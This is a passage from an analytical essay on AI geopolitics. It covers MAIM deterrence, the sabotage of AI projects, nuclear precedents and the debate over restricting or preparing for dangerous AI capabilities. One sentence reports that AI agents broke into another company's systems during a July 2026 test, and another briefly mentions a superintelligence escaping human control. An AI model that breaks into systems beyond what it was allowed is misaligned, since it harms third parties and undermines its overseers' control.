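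Estimates of how long a recursion would take fall on both sides of that figure. Abecassis writes that some people think it could be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to, which Hendrycks and Khoja take to mean days or weeks. They say most projections give months to years. If it turned out to be too fast, they suggest agreeing on an earlier line, which governments could enforce through inspections.

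### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Modern AI is in some ways an easy target. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Most AI companies have poor security and depend on fragile supply chains. Protecting all of this would take years and slow down whoever tried it.

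But damaging a project is easier than ending it. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr later summarised their argument that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI's essay adds that developers would notice many kinds of interference and could return to an earlier copy of the model. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant but probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Stuxnet is among the most sophisticated acts of sabotage on record, yet Iran continued to enrich uranium.

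The essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants play governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued, but more slowly. The essay's author had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even bombing halted AI development, though he admits he has seen only a few.

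If sabotage only causes a delay, deterrence becomes much harder. Suppose a successful attack halves the value of the prize instead of eliminating it. With d and s at 0.9, the prize is still worth 59.5 on average, while the penalty and the cost total 26.2, so the bid goes ahead. Even if detection and sabotage never failed, the prize would be worth 50 and the penalty and the cost would total 30, so the bid would still go ahead.

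Rehman and colleagues identify a related weakness. A government loses its project whether it gives the project up or continues and has it sabotaged. If the saboteur inflicts no further penalty, a determined government risks little more than the project's costs by trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against such a government. The government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if rivals threatened mainly the recursion. If it protected its project and ignored every warning, others would learn what it intended. These are real advantages, but they are advantages of a policy that slows a rival rather than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that MAIM aims to hold off superintelligence only "for some years", until governments have something more stable.

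### The danger of raising the penalty

When denial is unreliable, a government can threaten punishment instead. In the example with d and s at 0.5, deterring the bid would take a penalty above 260, more than two and a half times the value of the prize. MIRI's essay argues that MAIM would probably have to rely on such penalties, and strategists generally consider threats of punishment less stable than a credible ability to make an attempt fail. A penalty that large would mean attacking targets other than AI in a country with nuclear weapons.

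The government making the threat also has to decide when to act on doubtful evidence. Suppose losing the race would cost it 100, sabotage works half the time, and an attack costs it 10 in expected retaliation. If the project is a real bid with probability p, attacking pays when

p × 0.5 × 100 > 10,

which means whenever p is above 20 per cent. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit a harmless project. If losing would cost 1,000, attacking pays at any probability above 2 per cent. The more a government fears superintelligence, the weaker the evidence on which it will be willing to strike.

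Rehman and colleagues warned that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's account of how that balance might fail, one side suspects that the other is about to attack its projects, concludes that it will lose unless it attacks first, and knows that the other side is reasoning the same way. The two sides could also misunderstand each other about what counts as an act of war. Rehman notes in the West Point article that the United States has no stated policy on which private AI companies it would defend as it defends military sites, so an attacker could badly misjudge the response.

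Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They see a government that threatens sabotage as defending itself against an aggressor that seeks total dominance. They are right that frightened governments might attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a public doctrine could also make governments think of sabotage sooner and prepare for it more thoroughly. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea that superintelligence opens a window for preventive strikes as hype about military AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, takes superintelligence as seriously as Hendrycks does, yet finds that a world in which states restrain each other by threatening sabotage carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

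Mazarr proposes almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect their data centres by dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win or slow the race. MAIM's supporters want data centres to stay vulnerable because nobody could stop a well-protected project. Mazarr wants them protected because a rival has less reason to strike first at something it can't destroy, as with submarines. His plan would be safer if superintelligence arrives gradually, but it offers little protection against a rival that is about to achieve dominance in secret.

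MIRI's essay proposes tying the threat to something visible, such as factories that make advanced chips or large concentrations of those chips. A government can find a chip factory years before anyone uses its products to train a superintelligence, so d would be much higher and speed would matter less. But countries would also have to give up, or at least postpone, many harmless uses of AI. Such a threat would work best as a way to enforce an agreement, since both countries are building these factories and data centres as fast as they can.

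### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, so there is some evidence of what preventive strikes achieve. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had supplied and which was not yet running. The attack removed one possible source of plutonium. But international inspectors monitored the reactor and French technicians worked there, so Iraq would have struggled to make bomb material in it unnoticed. The strike probably strengthened Iraq's effort to build a bomb, because Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed.

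The strike on Syria in September 2007 worked better. Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor that Syria had secretly built in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel didn't publicly acknowledge its role until 2018, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid retaliating without losing face. Syria cleared the site and apparently never rebuilt the reactor. The bombing was only one reason, because Syria also depended on foreign help that was now exposed, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

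American and Israeli leaders had good photographs of the Syrian reactor but disagreed about what the photographs proved. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it because his intelligence agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had little confidence that there was a weapons programme. Evidence about a foreign AI project would usually be much more ambiguous than a photograph of a reactor.

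These strikes are also poor evidence that the threat of attack deters. After Osirak, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, announced that Israel would not allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction. Syria began building its reactor about twenty years later anyway, presumably because it expected to keep the project secret (a low d in the earlier condition). Israel's threat may have discouraged other governments from starting programmes, but there is no way to count those cases.

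Iraq and Syria had few ways to hurt Israel in return, and each had built a single reactor that a few aircraft could destroy. The closer parallel to MAIM is China in the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and his co-authors mention, the United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. A State Department study had argued that bombing would probably only delay the programme and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. No state has openly bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a new weapon, but MAIM would require the United States and China to be ready to do so.

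### What governments said in 2026

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The same three authors were more cautious in their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime".

Some American statements in 2026 would have alarmed a rival that thought this way. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a White House framework from March that refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In May, Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The framework is mainly about domestic law, and "dominance" may mean little more than selling the most AI. But according to MAIM, a bid for dominance provokes sabotage, and the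 US government was publicly announcing one.

China does not seem to have reacted as the theory predicts. Mazarr found early in 2026 that neither government appeared to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. By most accounts, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, considered adopting AI as important as having the best models, and did not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Later in the year, the two governments set up their AI dialogue and their channel for reporting incidents, without publicly threatening each other's projects. Such a channel would be useful under MAIM because either side could use it to explain an activity that alarmed the other.

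Some of what MAIM describes is already happening. Both countries spy on each other's AI companies, and American chip controls are meant to slow a rival's progress without attacking it. MIRI's essay asks why, if MAIM is already in force, governments have not gone further than export controls. One possible answer is that nobody has yet come close enough to superintelligence to trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that military planners are already preparing to disrupt foreign data centres, since that is part of their job. That may well be true, but preparations kept secret from a foreign government cannot deter it.

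## Whether to restrict dangerous AI or prepare for its spread

Threats between governments can't stop criminals or terrorists from using a model that anyone can download. Governments can try to keep dangerous capabilities from them for as long as possible, or prepare society to cope once the capabilities have spread. Both policies assume that spread is harmful, though some scholars have disputed this even for nuclear weapons.

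### Waltz and Sagan on more nuclear states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or a rapid one. He thought leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win and know that even defeat will do limited damage. A leader who attacks a nuclear state may lose several cities, and can see without careful calculation that the war isn't worth it. Leaders don't have to be wise to be deterred, only "sensitive to costs". Waltz gave the example of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, who stopped provoking Britain once it looked as if British troops might come.

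Even a small arsenal can deter, because an attacker has to be sure of destroying all of it. In 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz's argument also relied on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. By his count seven states had acquired them in 35 years, or one every five years, which gave each state time to learn caution.

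Scott Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter that grew out of a 1994 article. He pointed out that armed forces handle the weapons, and that large organisations follow routines, lose sight of their wider aims, and contain units that pursue their own interests, so they don't behave like one sensible person. Stable deterrence requires that nobody attacks a rival who is still building a bomb, that some weapons would survive a first strike, and that none goes off by accident or without permission. Sagan thought armed forces could fail at all three, especially where civilians control them weakly. For example, officers are trained to think about winning and tend to leave the aftermath to politicians, so they are more inclined to strike a rival before it gets stronger.

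Sagan had collected examples in an earlier book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a Minnesota base shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off alarms at other airfields. Faulty wiring at a Wisconsin airfield triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Later events have not settled the argument. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, and the fighting killed about a thousand soldiers. Waltz's supporters can say that the war stayed small, while Sagan's can say that the two countries fought even though both had nuclear weapons.

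Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. If each nuclear state has a 0.1 per cent chance every year of a failure that leads to nuclear use, the chance of at least one such failure in fifty years is 36 per cent with nine states and 59 per cent with eighteen. Waltz would have rejected this calculation, since he expected new nuclear states to make wars rarer and so lower everyone's risk.

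### Waltz's premises applied to AI

Waltz's argument needs few holders, holders who fear punishment, and a weapon that is useful mainly for deterring attack.

| Holder | Few of them? | Can others punish them? | Useful mainly to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Waltz |
| States with advanced AI | Only until others catch up | Yes, if they are identified | No |
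| AI companies | Yes, at the frontier | Yes, through courts and regulators | No, they sell it |
| People with an open-weight model | No | Only if they are caught and care | No |

Advanced AI gives a state many ways to do harm without risking its own destruction. Governments already use cyberattacks constantly, whereas nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread worldwide and caused roughly $10 billion in damage. Western governments responded with sanctions and criminal charges, a much milder response than a state could expect after a nuclear attack.

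AI companies are few and have much to lose, so they meet two of the conditions better than individuals do. But Sagan's criticism also applies to them. A company's sales department wants to release a model, while its safety team may want to wait, and neither represents the whole company. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which OpenAI presumably did not want.

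Waltz's argument fails completely for individuals, because some would attack whatever happened to them, as in Bostrom's story of easy nukes. Waltz distinguished deterrence from discouraging attacks by building defences so strong that nobody thinks attacking is worthwhile. If millions of people have a dangerous capability, then of the two, only strong defences can discourage them all.

### The case for wide access

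Advocates of open weights think restriction is often more dangerous than spread. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that large institutions could use them to hold off attackers who have fewer chips. He also thought closing American models would mostly hurt allies, since foreign spies could steal the weights anyway. Meta has since kept some of its own models closed. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if only governments and a few companies are allowed to have the strongest models, everyone else loses the means to check them.

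Open weights probably spread power less than these arguments imply, because a company with many chips can run far more copies of a model than a university can, and users depend on developers to keep publishing new models. Still, nobody can take a model away from a user who has the weights, which matters a lot to people who distrust the provider or its government.

Restrictions can also protect companies that sell closed models from cheaper competition. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that debates on AI policy conflate national security with the protection of established firms. These firms' interest in restrictions is a reason to examine their claims closely, but it doesn't make the claims false, and companies that sell chips or give models away have the opposite interest.

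In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommended *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), also published by the institute, they called nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat the controls everywhere at once, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on them alone. Resilience spreads the defences among many institutions, so one failure matters less.

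Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about how far the restrictions would have to go. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so a government that wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to license new models, restrict open ones, and perhaps limit paid access. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept milder measures, such as testing models before release, if these give defenders time to prepare.

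Kapoor and Narayanan take their main historical evidence from software security. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, and for years they have found flaws faster than any person can. Anyone can download them, but they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can run the tools first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough and that fifteen-year-olds could once bring down leading websites. But a website can be running again the next day, so this history is weak evidence about attacks that kill people.

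### The case for restriction

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that technologies which favour defenders should spread widely. They want to restrict technologies that favour attackers and can cause a catastrophe, and they call the cases in between debatable. They would restrict AI help with engineered pathogens and with attacks on power grids and water systems. They propose tracking advanced chips so that smugglers can't supply terrorists or small hostile states, guarding model weights against theft, and getting companies to build models that refuse dangerous requests. They expect rival governments to cooperate on this because terrorists threaten all of them.

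A virus copies itself, so a small release can become a pandemic before anyone has a treatment. Many viruses that have circulated for decades still have no cure. An attacker also needs to succeed only once. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They fear what a similar group could do with an AI that explained each step. They say the cult had limited expertise, but it had trained scientists and plenty of money. Its attempts to spread anthrax still failed, partly because it grew a harmless vaccine strain. The example supports both sides, because good advice might have corrected that mistake, but making a biological weapon was hard even for a rich group with laboratories.

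Critics answer that many other things help people build weapons. AI Frontiers observes that a country with more physics PhDs can acquire weapons of mass destruction more easily, yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons. But a degree takes years and produces one physicist, whose teachers and colleagues may notice something wrong, while anybody can use a downloaded model within hours. A fairer test is how much a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine and a library. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, calls this *marginal risk* and reports that most studies of misuse hadn't measured it.

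Because nobody can recall published weights, waiting can be worthwhile even when a model is probably harmless. The company can still publish it a year later. Suppose a year's access to a model is worth b to the public, and there is a probability p that the model makes possible a harm of size H. If a year of testing would reveal the danger, waiting is better when

p × H > b.

With b at 10 and H at 1,000, the company should wait if p is above 1 per cent. Waiting is harder to justify if the tests would reveal nothing, or if somebody else is about to publish a similar model, because it then loses the benefit and prevents little harm.

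A general model also doesn't fit neatly into the classes that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because the same weights may favour defenders in software and attackers in biology. Unless the developer can remove the dangerous ability, it has to publish both abilities or neither.

### When both sides have the same tool

The balance of offence and defence depends on how good a technology is and who uses it, as well as on the kind of technology. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an AI tool finds each of them with probability a. The defender runs the tool first and repairs whatever it finds. An attacker then runs it and succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. If the two searches are independent, the attacker's chance of success is

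1 − (1 − a(1 − a))¹⁰.

If the defender never runs the tool, the chance is 1 − (1 − a)¹⁰.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker succeeds if the defender uses the tool | Attacker succeeds if the defender doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 9% | Almost 100% |

At first, improving the tool helps attackers, even against careful defenders. Once it finds nearly every flaw, careful defenders become much safer and careless ones have no chance. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) describes this pattern. In practice, two runs of the same tool would probably find many of the same flaws, which is better for the defender than the table suggests.

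The example assumes that the defender starts first. If a developer publishes a strong model without warning, attackers and defenders start on the same day, and an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to find and fix them all. For this reason, it made sense for Anthropic to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, even though comparable models soon followed.

### Adaptation buffers

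In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes a way to combine the two policies. She uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

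Toner objects to long-term nonproliferation because she thinks misuse usually requires a fixed level of AI ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large garden because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

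The value of a buffer depends on how long the defence takes. If attackers get a capability L months after it first appears, and the defence is ready after D months, society is exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L. With a buffer of 6 months, a defence that takes 4 months is ready 2 months early, while one that takes 18 months leaves society exposed for a year.

| Defence | Exposed with a 6-month lag | Exposed with a 12-month lag |
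|---|---|---|
| Takes 4 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| Takes 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Takes 18 months, begun 8 months early | 4 months | 0 months |

Suppose each month of exposure carries a 2 per cent chance of a serious attack. The chance of at least one attack is then about 22 per cent over twelve months and about 11 per cent over six. Six more months of restriction therefore halve the risk, even though everybody eventually gets the capability. For the defence that takes four months, the same restriction gains nothing and withholds a useful model. If officials respond to the extra time by starting work six months later, they lose all of the benefit.

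The last row of the table shows why Toner wants better forecasts as well as short delays. If developers test their models for early signs of a dangerous ability, defenders can start preparing before it arrives. She supports keeping new frontier models private at first, and she suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. She does disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues, who, as she reads them, want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

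Toner says that buffers might not be enough. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. Several dangerous capabilities could also arrive close together. If a new one appeared every 6 months and each defence took 18 months to build, governments would be working on three defences at once. She doesn't think adaptation would protect people from a superintelligence that escaped human control, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

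Governments may also waste the time they gain by restricting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think American officials find restriction tempting because the president can act alone to impose it on a few companies, while resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among agencies, states, hospitals and utilities. Koonin, in a paper on AI regulation for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, recommends moving towards resilience, partly because restraint is hard to verify and means giving up valuable uses of AI. But a disorganised government may struggle both to restrict AI and to prepare for its spread.

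### Repairing software and stopping a pathogen

Software developers can sometimes act well before open-weight models catch up with the most capable ones. When Mozilla repaired the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, open-weight models were still months behind, so Mozilla could publish the repairs before attackers had a comparable open model to look for the same flaws. Most copies of Firefox also update automatically.

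But Firefox is an unusually favourable case. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of critical infrastructure can leave software unrepaired for years because they can't shut the system down, the supplier has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England, many of which hadn't installed the repair. AI can write repairs faster, but hospitals still need time to install them. Publishing a repair also puts slow users at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and repaired versions of a program to find the flaw.

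Slow adoption is dangerous here because it delays defence. A hospital, for example, has to find the money, train staff and test the changes before it can use a new model to protect itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations will adopt advanced AI slowly. If it is right, defenders will adapt faster too, which would reduce this danger.

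Defending against a new pathogen takes longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the year. In December, Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine. By then about 1.5 million people had died by official counts, and most of the world waited longer for doses. A better AI could have saved only a little of that time by designing the vaccine faster.

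Governments can prepare other defences without knowing which pathogen to expect. Toner's suggestions include stocks of protective equipment, wider monitoring for disease, factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. Kapoor and Narayanan favour similar checks, since an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master laboratory skills that no text fully conveys. Several of these projects would take years, so a six-month buffer is only long enough to start them.

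Their urgency depends on how much AI helps people who couldn't otherwise make a pathogen. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had less alarming results. It gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the core steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain that too.

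The trial is evidence that laboratory skill was still an obstacle in 2025. But so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a moderate benefit from AI. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist might gain more from AI advice. The models it used are now more than a year old.

### Facts that would favour each policy

The choice between restriction and preparation can differ from one capability to the next. It depends mainly on how long a defence takes compared with the lag, and on whether anything is left to restrict.

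| If, for a given capability, | the better policy is |
|---|---|
| defenders can finish within the existing lag | preparation, with early access for defenders |
| defenders need longer, but can finish | both, because each month of delay removes a month of exposure |
| no defence works and one attack could kill millions | restriction for as long as possible |
| comparable weights are already public | preparation, since restriction comes too late |

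Well-maintained software is in the first row. Hospitals and power grids are mostly in the second, and a government could move them towards the first by paying for faster repairs. Engineered pathogens are probably in the second row too, with a defence time of years, but a pathogen that could evade vaccines, masks and monitoring would belong in the third. The case for restricting biological abilities now would be stronger with evidence that new models greatly help novices in the laboratory, and weaker with evidence that even experts gain little.

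Developers may be able to restrict biological abilities without withholding whole models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model did about as well as before on other subjects, and it resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material. But it could still use such information when given it in a prompt, so an attacker with the right papers would be able to supply what the model lacked. The method would also work poorly for hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned most of what it needs to attack software.
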